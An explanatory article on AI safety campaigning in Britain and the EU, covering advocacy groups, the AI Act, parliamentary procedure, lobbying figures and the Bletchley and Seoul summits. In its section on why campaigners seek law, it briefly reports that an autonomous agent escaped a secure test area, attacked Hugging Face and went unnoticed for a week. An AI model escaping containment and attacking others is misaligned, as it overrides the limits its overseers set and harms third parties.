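# AI safety advocacy in the United Kingdom and the European Union

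## Who campaigns for AI safety in Britain and the EU, and what do they want?

Charities, think tanks and campaign groups in the United Kingdom and the European Union want binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence. Researchers had worried about AI safety for years, but organised lobbying grew rapidly in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In London, campaigners lobby ministers, MPs and members of the House of Lords. In Brussels, they lobby the European Commission, which drafts EU law, and the European Parliament and the Council of national governments, which amend and pass it.

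The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission calls the first legal framework on AI anywhere (*AI Act*), came into force in August 2024, so campaigners in Brussels now spend much of their time defending it and pressing officials to enforce it. Britain has no comparable law. In November 2026 a committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

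### Frontier, general-purpose, superintelligent

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an Out-Law news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons, uses the term for the latest models under development. Legislators find the idea awkward because the leading models keep changing, so a law that named today's would soon cover the wrong ones.

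The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "general-purpose AI model", for a model that can competently do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. During the 2023 negotiations, people more often said "foundation model". The category includes many modest systems as well as frontier ones, so the Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce those it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

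Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, usually means hypothetical future AI that would outperform humans at almost all cognitive tasks, though some people use the word for less or more capable systems. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, a column for Fortune, Ahmed (2026) equates it with artificial general intelligence, which more often means AI at roughly the human level. *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, by the London campaign group ControlAI, describes superintelligence as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

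ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* drops the comparison with human minds and defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition would exclude a program that outclassed every living mathematician but posed no threat to the state, and include a system with much more uneven abilities that could put the police out of action.

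### Why ask for law at all?

Britain has so far relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The AI Security Institute, a government body that dates from 2023, tests frontier models that their developers agree to share. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the results but said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before its release, disclosure when something goes wrong, or action when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. Such a disagreement is the hardest case, because the institute cannot make the company act when its judgment would matter most.

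Events in 2026 gave the argument some force. In July OpenAI revealed that an autonomous agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped a secure test area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ahmed relays reports that the agent had been outside for a week before OpenAI noticed. The incident is a strong example for campaigners who want mandatory incident reporting, although a reporting duty alone would not have helped OpenAI notice sooner. In November the AI Security Institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that existing safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

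The same MPs raise a serious objection to national law, which is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain or running one in a British data centre, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. The EU has more bargaining power because its market is far larger, but it faces the same limit. British campaigners therefore often attach an international demand to a domestic one. ControlAI's bill, for instance, would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

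### The campaigners

Some groups are motivated by the possibility that AI could end human life. Their common reference point is a one-sentence warning that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023 with the signatures of leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Guardian covered it in *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (Abdul, 2023). The warning proposed no remedy, and the groups that took up the cause have chosen different ones.

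ControlAI, founded and run by Andrea Miotti, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It is a non-profit company in Britain and has an American arm whose tax status permits lobbying. ControlAI's *About Us* lists draft bills, videos, press coverage and outreach to policymakers among its activities. By Ahmed's count, more than 125 British lawmakers had backed its campaign by July 2026. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands, wants a restriction that would take effect sooner, an international halt to training more powerful general systems until people know how to make them safe. Its British branch is tiny. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the branch's first year, put its minimum costs at £100,000 a year, and the branch then had money from its international parent only until the end of June 2026.

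The Future of Life Institute has much the same fear of extinction as the street protesters, but it is older and richer and works closer to the institutions. It is an American non-profit with staff who follow the AI Act in Brussels, where Risto Uuk writes its fortnightly bulletin on the law. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

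Policy institutes mostly accept that companies will go on building stronger models, and want the state to be able to see what the companies are doing and step in. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the British government on extreme risks, from pandemics to AI. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute to study how data and AI affect society. The institute looks at AI in hospitals, schools and public services as well as frontier models. The Future Society focuses on the rules for general-purpose models and on the AI Office, which supervises those models within the European Commission. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British law, including several that such institutes already work on: statutory access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, incident reporting and a power to stop a deployment.

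Digital-rights and consumer groups were campaigning against facial recognition in public places and unfair automated decisions before most politicians had heard of large language models. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of civil-liberties organisations, and BEUC is the federation of Europe's national consumer associations. Access Now defends human rights online across the world. Corporate Europe Observatory differs from these groups in that it monitors lobbying, including by the AI industry. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, an article for openDemocracy, Breese (2026) describes legislators torn between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harm. Campaigners sometimes disagree over the same choice.

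| Organisation | Founded | Base | Main demand | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 2023 | London | A ban on developing superintelligence | Briefings for lawmakers, draft bills, media campaigns |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Utrecht; UK branch in London | An international pause in training more powerful general AI | Protests, volunteers' letters to politicians |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | United States; staff in Brussels | Strict duties for general-purpose models; no superintelligence without proof of safety and public consent | Open letters, policy papers, newsletter |
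| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | About 2019 | London | Government readiness for extreme risks, including a system for reporting AI incidents | Advice to officials, policy papers |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 2018 | London | Independent regulation with legal powers, for everyday AI as well as the frontier | Research, surveys of public attitudes |
| The Future Society | 2014 | United States and Brussels | Enforceable duties on model developers and a strong AI Office | Policy research, expert consultations |
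| EDRi | 2002 | Brussels | Protection of fundamental rights, including bans on biometric mass surveillance | Joint statements, proposed amendments |
| BEUC | 1962 | Brussels | Safe products, and redress for consumers whom AI harms | Lobbying, complaints to regulators |
| Access Now | 2009 | New York; office in Brussels | Human-rights limits on AI | Legal analysis, coalition campaigns |
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 1997 | Brussels | Less corporate influence over EU law | Document requests, investigations |

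### The other side

Few model developers reject regulation outright, but they disagree about how much they would accept. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has gone furthest among the heads of the large companies. In November 2026 he proposed American legislation with mandatory risk assessments before training, independent tests that would let a government block an unsafe model, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. But he called a pause or halt infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, judged his outline more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Groups that want reporting duties could therefore find an ally in Anthropic, even though it opposes ControlAI.

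Large developers can also put their case in person. When Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined AI, it heard from Google, Microsoft and Meta before questioning the minister. But much of the routine lobbying goes through trade associations, which can promote an industry's shared interests without exposing any one member.

| Association | Founded | Base | Main demand | Usual method |
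|---|---|---|---|---|
| techUK | 2013, from an older body | London | Reliance on existing regulators, with any new law narrow | Consultation responses, meetings with officials |
| DigitalEurope | 1999, under another name | Brussels | More time and less paperwork under the AI Act | Position papers, joint industry statements |
| CCIA Europe | 1972 (American parent) | Brussels | Delay and simplification of the AI Act | Position papers, press statements, lobbying |

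It is harder to say where governments stand, because the ministers who would write safety rules also want their countries to have their own AI companies. When asked in the Lords about AI legislation in July 2026, the British government pointed to "sovereign capability", meaning AI that the country controls, and to a forthcoming bill on regulation for growth, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Breese reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Burnham has since sounded far more alarmed, but in the 10 Downing Street statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluation, neither of which creates a legal duty.

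EU institutions have also sought both to restrain AI and to promote it. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for pacing frontier models, as Euronews reported in *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Ten months earlier her Commission had proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. In November, Members of the European Parliament passed a resolution by 405 votes to 133. It included calls to scale up European technology and to negotiate an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* in The Brussels Times.

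Some supporters of strict rules also want a national AI industry. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's effort in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and also serious investment in British AI. The two aims are compatible in principle, since a government can ban superintelligence and subsidise less capable systems. They would conflict if the subsidised companies came to believe that they had to build systems close to the banned level to compete.

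### Chronology

- 21 April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 30 May 2023: Scientists and company heads warn publicly that AI could cause human extinction.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 8 December 2023: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, including rules for general-purpose models.
- 4 July 2024: Labour wins the British general election after promising binding regulation of the most powerful models.
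- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- 19 November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, to amend and delay parts of the Act.
- June 2026: MEPs approve the changes, as the European Parliament announced in *AI Act* (2026); they take effect in July.
- 8 September 2026: The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduces ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence, which the government declines to support, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.
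- 18 November 2026: The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee publishes its list of ten gaps in British AI law.
- 30 November–1 December 2026: Burnham warns MPs that AI could outrun human control, and 10 Downing Street sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries.

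## How do Westminster and Brussels make law, and who gets heard?

ControlAI has written a bill, but only an MP or a peer can introduce it, and bills nearly always need government support to pass because ministers control most of the time in the House of Commons. In Brussels, a group has to persuade the European Commission to propose a law, then find allies in two other institutions that can each rewrite it. British campaigners mostly lobby for a decision to legislate, while those in Brussels spend much more of their time on the wording of laws.

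### Westminster

Commons rules put government business first at every sitting, with a few exceptions. The most important exception for campaigners is the private member's bill, a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister. According to the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019), the Commons sets aside 13 Fridays a session for these bills, or about 65 hours.

An MP's best chance of getting their own bill into law is the private members' bill ballot, a lottery held at the start of each session. A deputy speaker draws 20 names, and those MPs' bills have priority on the first seven Fridays set aside for private members' bills. MPs can enter without a subject in mind, so the winners can expect campaign groups, constituents and their own parties to press causes on them. In September 2024, 458 MPs entered, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *The Private Members' Bill Ballot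 2024* (2024). The 20 winners had about six weeks before they introduced their bills.

An MP without a lottery place can use the Ten Minute Rule to make a ten-minute speech for a bill on a Tuesday or Wednesday, just after question time, when the chamber gets more attention than on a Friday. An opponent may speak for the same length of time and can force a vote on whether the bill may be introduced. The MP can also present a bill without a speech. Peers can introduce bills too, and the Lords does not limit them to a fixed amount of time, but a bill that passes there still needs an MP to sponsor it and time on a Friday in the Commons.

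The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* reports that MPs and peers introduced 2,516 such bills from 2010 to 2024. Of these, 110 became law, a little over 4 per cent.

| Type of bill | What the sponsor gets | Became law, 2010–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Commons ballot bill | Priority on the first seven Fridays | Three-quarters of the total, so about 80 to 85 |
| Ten Minute Rule bill | A short speech at a busy hour | 5 |
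| Presentation bill | A title on the order paper and no debate | The remainder, about 15 to 20 |
| Lords private member's bill | Debate in the Lords, then a queue in the Commons | 5 |

The institute does not say how many bills of each type MPs introduced, but with 20 lottery places in each of about a dozen sessions, roughly a third of the ballot bills must have passed. That figure overstates how useful the ballot is to outsiders, because some winners take a "handout bill", which a government department has drafted and ministers already support. Earlier figures are similar. PoliticsHome gives success rates of 3 to 6 per cent for most sessions between 1997 and 2015, and all seven private members' bills that became law in the 2019–21 session began in the ballot.

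Opponents of a private member's bill rarely need to win a vote. Speeches on a Friday have no time limit, so one or two MPs can talk until the main business ends at 2.30pm. The bill's supporters can cut them off only if 100 MPs vote to do so, on a day when most are in their constituencies. A bill whose turn has not come by 2.30pm can still advance, but a single objection stops it, and the Hansard Society notes that the objection often comes from the government. Ministers can also block a bill later if it would cost public money, because it then needs a "money resolution" before a committee can go through its clauses, and only the government can propose one. In the Parliament of 2019 to 2024, just one private member's bill faced a vote at second reading, the debate on a bill's principle, so campaigners whose bill fails may never learn how many MPs opposed it.

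A private member's bill that fails can still prompt the government to act. The Conservative MP Christopher Chope blocked a bill against upskirting (photographing under someone's clothes without consent) in 2018 and another on female genital mutilation in 2019, and the government then took up both causes. Private members' bills legalised abortion and decriminalised homosexuality in the 1960s, though most successful ones since then have been narrow or technical. Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence, which is neither narrow nor technical, was scheduled for its second reading in the Commons on 13 November 2026. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it is unlikely to get much further without government support. A majority of MPs can take control of the Commons timetable from ministers, as happened twice in 2019 to prevent a no-deal Brexit, but AI has not yet split the governing party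 as Brexit did.

Outsiders have more leverage over a bill that the government wants to pass. No party has a majority in the Lords, so the government can lose votes on amendments there. MPs must then accept each change, reject it or offer an alternative, and the bill goes back and forth until the two Houses agree, a stage called ping-pong. AI and copyright dominated this stage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Delay gave peers bargaining power, and ministers accepted a duty to report on the subject, but peers did not get the disclosure duty they had voted for. The elected House usually wins on the main point. An amendment must also fit the subject of the bill, so campaigners have to wait for a suitable bill.

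Parliament's other tools produce statements. In Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber, backbenchers choose the subject and a minister has to reply, but MPs cannot vote on it. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, secured one such debate on AI before the Delhi summit of February 2026. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* records the speech of Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, who challenged the government to bring the United States and China together on AI safety and wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence. A select committee can question ministers and companies in public and recommend a law. The government normally replies to the committee's report but can reject the recommendation. Written questions take the least effort. They put a minister's position on the record, where campaigners can quote it, though ministers are practised at answering without committing themselves.

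### Brussels

The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, so a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) cannot do what Sobel did. Once the Commission publishes a proposal, the Parliament and the Council each work out their own version. One or two MEPs, called rapporteurs, lead the drafting for the Parliament, and lobbyists of every kind want to meet them. Negotiators from the three institutions then settle the final text in private meetings called trilogues.

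Trilogue negotiators work from a table that sets the Commission's, the Parliament's and the Council's texts side by side, with a fourth column for the compromise. In 2023 Meta sent governments its own 134-page version of this table, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Meta filled the fourth column with suggested rewordings of dozens of articles and its reasons for them. Officials can paste text like that straight into a draft, but most charities could not afford the staff to write it.

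Corporate Europe Observatory obtained other companies' lobbying papers through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. The Commission must also answer such requests, but individual MEPs do not have to, so lobbying of the Parliament is harder to document.

A few large countries can hold up a law in the Council. Most legislation, including the AI Act, needs the support of 55 per cent of member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35 per cent of the population can therefore block it. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, so they need only one more state, however small. They may not need a formal vote, because the country that holds the Council's presidency negotiates on behalf of the others and has little reason to agree a text it expects them to reject. In 2023 resistance from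 those three governments stalled the talks on foundation models. A campaign that has won over the Parliament can still fail because of opposition from French or German ministers, who have national AI companies to consider.

The details of what companies have to do are settled after the law passes. The Commission writes guidelines on how it interprets the text, private standards bodies write the technical specifications, and a code of practice covers general-purpose models. Standards work is slow and takes several hours a week. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies keep whole teams for it and that consultants can join without naming their clients. The claim about consultants is hard to check because their clients are not disclosed. The time burden is easier to believe, since few charities could spare someone for years of committee meetings.

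Companies also contested the code. In early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory's account of unequal access to the drafting. The Commission can also propose changes to the law itself, as it did with the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) traces parts of that proposal to industry demands.

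Britain has the same problem in principle, because ministers often fill in the detail of an Act through regulations, and a later Parliament can repeal the Act. British AI safety campaigners have not yet faced this problem because Parliament has not passed the law they want.

### One demand, two routes

A group might want to require pre-release testing by outside experts for every frontier model, but in Britain a developer can still refuse. According to Mondaq's commentary, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute before release.

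The group would probably first ask a friendly MP to put a written question, to get the minister's current position on record. It would then send evidence to a select committee and hope for a recommendation. Campaigners had reached this stage by November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory access to models as a gap. A Westminster Hall debate would then require the minister to defend that gap aloud.

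Next the group needs a bill, and the drafting matters a great deal if an MP drawn in the private member's bill ballot takes up the cause. A private member's bill cannot have higher public spending as its main purpose. Even if spending were only a secondary effect, a duty on the AI Security Institute to test every model would cost public money, so the government could stop the bill by never proposing a money resolution. The drafters could reduce the public cost by making developers hire approved testers at their own expense, but somebody would still have to approve the testers. An opponent could also block even a well-drafted bill by talking until time runs out on a Friday.

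The group has a better chance with a government bill on a related subject. A peer can propose an amendment requiring outside testing, and if the Lords vote for it, the Commons must consider it. Government whips will tell their MPs to vote it down. The group makes progress only if ministers decide that a concession is less trouble than sending the bill between the two Houses again, and the concession may well be a consultation or a report. If no suitable bill appears, the group will have a long wait. The present session began in May 2026, and according to Mondaq's commentary, the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its programme of bills, is not expected before late 2027.

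In Brussels the same demand has already been through most of the legislative process. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its uses and did not cover foundation models. In late 2022 the Council extended some duties to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions to the Commission for later. The Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023, in a draft that referred to independent experts. Microsoft asked governments to delete those references, and the US government suggested in an informal paper that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. By October the trilogue was considering regular outside vetting for the most capable models, but the three large governments then objected.

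The final Act lets developers of models with systemic risk do the required testing themselves. The AI Office may run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act left the question of when developers should bring in outsiders to the voluntary code of practice. The code was finished more than four years after the Commission proposed the Act, and a group that cared about the word "independent" would have had to follow it through every draft.

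British campaigners therefore have one gatekeeper to persuade, and very little to show for their work until it agrees. In the EU, campaigners can win something at each stage and lose most of it at the next, so the process favours those who can afford to attend every stage.

### Who gets heard in Brussels?

Organisations that lobby the EU declare their lobbying budgets in its Transparency Register. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, have added up the technology industry's declarations every two years since 2021. The total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, when Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) counted 651 companies and associations. By 2025 it had reached €151 million, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report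 claims*. The ten biggest spenders accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total, including €10 million from Meta.

Most organisations declare a range instead of an exact sum. According to a press report, *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, the two groups used the bottom of each range, so their total is probably too low for the industry's EU lobbying as a whole. That total covers every subject, from online advertising to data protection, and nobody can say how much of it went on lobbying about AI.

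Some of the growth may come from better disclosure. The 2025 total covers 733 organisations, 82 more than in 2023 (TechCentral.ie, *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels*, 2025). In December 2024 the Commission barred more than 1,400 of its officials from meeting unregistered lobbyists, and 4,112 organisations of all kinds joined the register the next year (Kergueno, *Who really has the EU's ear?*, Transparency International EU, 2026). Some of the new technology firms may have been lobbying for years before they registered. But the average declared budget also rose, from about €174,000 to €206,000, which new registrations alone would not explain.

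LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by looking only at organisations that declare at least €1 million a year. On 11 May 2026 there were 23 in the technology sector, declaring €73 million between them. This group is narrower than the 733, so its lower total does not mean that spending has fallen. The combined budget of technology firms and associations above the threshold has risen by 57.8 per cent since 2020, although their number has not grown. The next-largest sector, finance, declared €66.75 million. Lobbyists still report their own figures, and few officials check them. Across all industries, LobbyControl excluded 16 of 189 entries as implausibly high, and it suspects other companies of declaring too little.

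Meeting records give a better indication of who gets heard on AI. In 2023 senior Commission officials logged 97 meetings on AI, of which companies and trade associations had 84, civil society 12 and academics one, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their private offices. Industry had a smaller share of meetings in the Parliament, where MEPs had logged 277 on AI by 12 October that year, 185 of them with industry and about one in ten with civil society. That industry share was up from 56 per cent in 2019–22, having grown as the negotiations became serious.

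Corporate Europe Observatory counted Parliament meetings by searching the public records for descriptions that mentioned AI in any language. This would have missed a meeting listed as "digital policy", even if it was entirely about the AI Act. The 2023 records are also less complete than today's, because MEPs were not all required to publish their meetings until the reforms that followed the Qatargate bribery scandal. Neither flaw obviously favours one side, and a gap of 84 to 12 would remain even if the counts were off by a good deal. However, the counts don't show how many meetings AI safety groups had, because the "civil society" category combines the Future of Life Institute with consumer associations and digital-rights campaigners.

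More recent figures cover the industry or the Commission as a whole. Big technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025, about three every working day, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. AI was the subject they lobbied on most, according to MLex's summary of the same research, *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

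Kergueno counted 27,523 Commission meetings on all subjects between December 2024 and late April 2026. Non-governmental organisations took part in 16 per cent of them but make up 27 per cent of the register, so even allowing for their smaller numbers they get meetings less often than companies do. LobbyControl, citing the news service Table.Media, reports that their share of meetings with commissioners' private offices fell from 22 per cent under von der Leyen's first Commission to 16 per cent under her second.

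The Commission also invited people to five workshops, which it called reality checks, while it was preparing the Digital Omnibus. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees. Companies have to comply and know where the rules cause problems, so it is reasonable to consult them. The people the rules protect also know something about how the rules work, but very few attendees represented them.

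The effect of this access is harder to measure. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (December 2023) blamed the French, German and Italian resistance on intense lobbying by the largest technology companies. The group's report a month earlier gave another explanation, that France had hopes for the start-up Mistral and Germany for Aleph Alpha. Governments that want a national champion have their own reason to resist costly regulation, even without lobbying from companies like Google. Both accounts may be right, and Mistral had opened its own lobbying office that summer.

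### Who gets heard in London?

British law does not require companies to declare their lobbying budgets, so there is no British figure to compare with the €151 million. Departments do publish lists of ministers' meetings. The technology department's list for October to December 2025 (DSIT, 2026) gives the minister, the date, the visitor and a line about the purpose of each meeting. One entry records that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, met Microsoft "to discuss UK Tech landscape". That description does not show whether they discussed AI legislation.

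Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an investigation by a newsletter on money and politics, used such lists to count 161 meetings between July and December 2024, Labour's first half-year in office. Ministers had 90 with executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and 24 with the lobby groups techUK and the Startup Coalition. Senior officials in two departments had the other 47, with the same five companies. The newsletter also obtained documents showing that, within weeks of the election, the government had invited Google's AI chief to "sense check" its new AI policy. The invitation is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, because it shows what the government wanted from him.

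Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, attracted most of the criticism. Stacey and Milmo (2025), in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*, counted 28 meetings in six months between Kyle and people in or close to the technology sector, a rate nearly 70 per cent higher than his Conservative predecessor's. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) found 15 meetings from January to March 2025, using a list of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The two analyses use different lists of companies, so their totals are not directly comparable. Kyle was unapologetic, saying that meeting technology companies was "how you deliver value for the public" (City AM, *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*).

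He had a point, since a technology secretary who avoided technology companies would be bad at the job. But none of these counts includes his meetings with charities, academics and safety researchers over the same months. Without those figures, readers can't judge whether he heard enough from anyone else, or compare Britain with the 84 to 12 in Brussels.

The published lists also omit meetings between companies and special advisers, the influential political appointees who work beside ministers. Departments such as DESNZ, the energy department, do publish these advisers' meetings with senior media figures. Chandra, one of Keir Starmer's advisers, had 16 undisclosed meetings with the heads of large American technology companies. The Guardian made four freedom of information requests over 12 months about his contacts with six companies, according to Hiru News' *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed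 meetings with top US tech bosses*. When it asked about all his other outside meetings, the Cabinet Office refused, calling the request "vexatious".

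## What did campaigners gain from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits?

The international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025 gave campaigners who could not get a law quickly another way to reach governments. After Bletchley they could quote 28 countries and the EU on the danger of catastrophic harm, and after Seoul, written promises from most of the leading developers. Paris gave very little to anyone worried about extreme risks. No company or government accepted a legal duty at any of the three summits, so compliance was voluntary.

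PauseAI's volunteers held small demonstrations around all three summits, but none of the summit texts contains the pause they wanted.

### Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, planned a small meeting on the risks of frontier AI. His representative, Matt Clifford, announced that only 100 people could attend because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. Companies that build frontier models were sure of a place, unlike most charities and trade unions.

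Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners complained to Sunak in an open letter. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, organised it with Connected by Data and Open Rights Group, which campaign on data and digital rights. Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO also signed. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories objected to the "closed door" format and to the agenda, which they thought focused on remote existential risks at the expense of harms people already suffered. Their examples included workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode, and discredited predictive policing. They asked for the people most exposed to such harms to have an equal say.

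The letter came too late to change the guest list. Its organisers took their case to a fringe event, the AI and Society Forum, held at the Wellcome Collection in London on the eve of the summit. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had consulted hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand, but this fell well short of the equal seat the signatories wanted.

ControlAI, which was new that autumn, thought extreme risk was the right subject but feared that governments would leave companies to manage it. It campaigned against "responsible scaling policies", which companies had begun to publish in September 2023. Under these policies, a company tests its models as they grow more capable, adds safeguards when a model reaches a set level of danger, and holds back if the safeguards are not ready. The company writes the policy and judges whether it has complied. ControlAI wanted to stop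 the governments at Bletchley from endorsing these policies as the way to go on building larger models.

The British government was already encouraging the approach. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that the government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies.

On 1 November, governments including China and the United States agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). In the sentence most useful to safety campaigners, they acknowledged the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also named loss of control as a possible cause, alongside misuse. Campaigners who raised the subject with ministers could previously expect to hear that it was speculative, but now the ministers' own governments had signed a statement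 taking it seriously.

The declaration contains much less about what anyone should do. It states that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and the governments encourage them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The phrase "responsible scaling policy" does not appear, so ControlAI avoided a formal endorsement of these policies. But a company that published one would be doing roughly what the governments encouraged. The governments also commend a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a phrase that a minister could quote against a new law.

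The Bletchley Declaration also includes the concerns raised in the open letter. It lists fairness, bias, privacy and human rights among the issues that need attention, and mentions AI in housing, employment and justice. But its closing agenda for joint work covers only frontier risks.

Campaigners do not deserve full credit for the declaration, since Sunak had chosen the subject before most of them began lobbying over the text. The practical results probably mattered more than the wording. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, and the governments agreed to meet again and backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known researchers to warn about extreme risks.

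On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it included ten countries, without China, as well as the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access by late April 2024. Campaigners therefore had an early example of an unfulfilled voluntary promise, less than six months after Bletchley and just before the companies made more.

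### Seoul

The day before the Seoul summit, *Science* published a paper by Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers. They argued that governments were unprepared for rapid progress and needed regulators with the power to enforce safety standards. Ministers and companies instead agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul summit's safety commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and France's Mistral AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

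| Clause | What each company promised | What it left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | When to take account of outside evaluations |
| II | To set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to monitor how close its models come | Where to put the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate" |
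| III | To explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased models from theft | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to spend |
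| VI | To assign people, responsibilities and resources to the work | How to supervise itself |
| VII | To be publicly transparent about clauses I to VI | Whether to withhold details because they are dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII | To explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing its models and its framework | Whether to involve outsiders, and when to explain |

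Clause IV, the strongest, commits a company in principle to abandon a model it cannot make safe, which is close to what PauseAI wants for all of the most powerful models. But the company sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards have worked. The commitments are in effect a responsible scaling policy for the whole industry, endorsed by the British and South Korean governments. That endorsement was a defeat for ControlAI, which had got its way on this issue at Bletchley.

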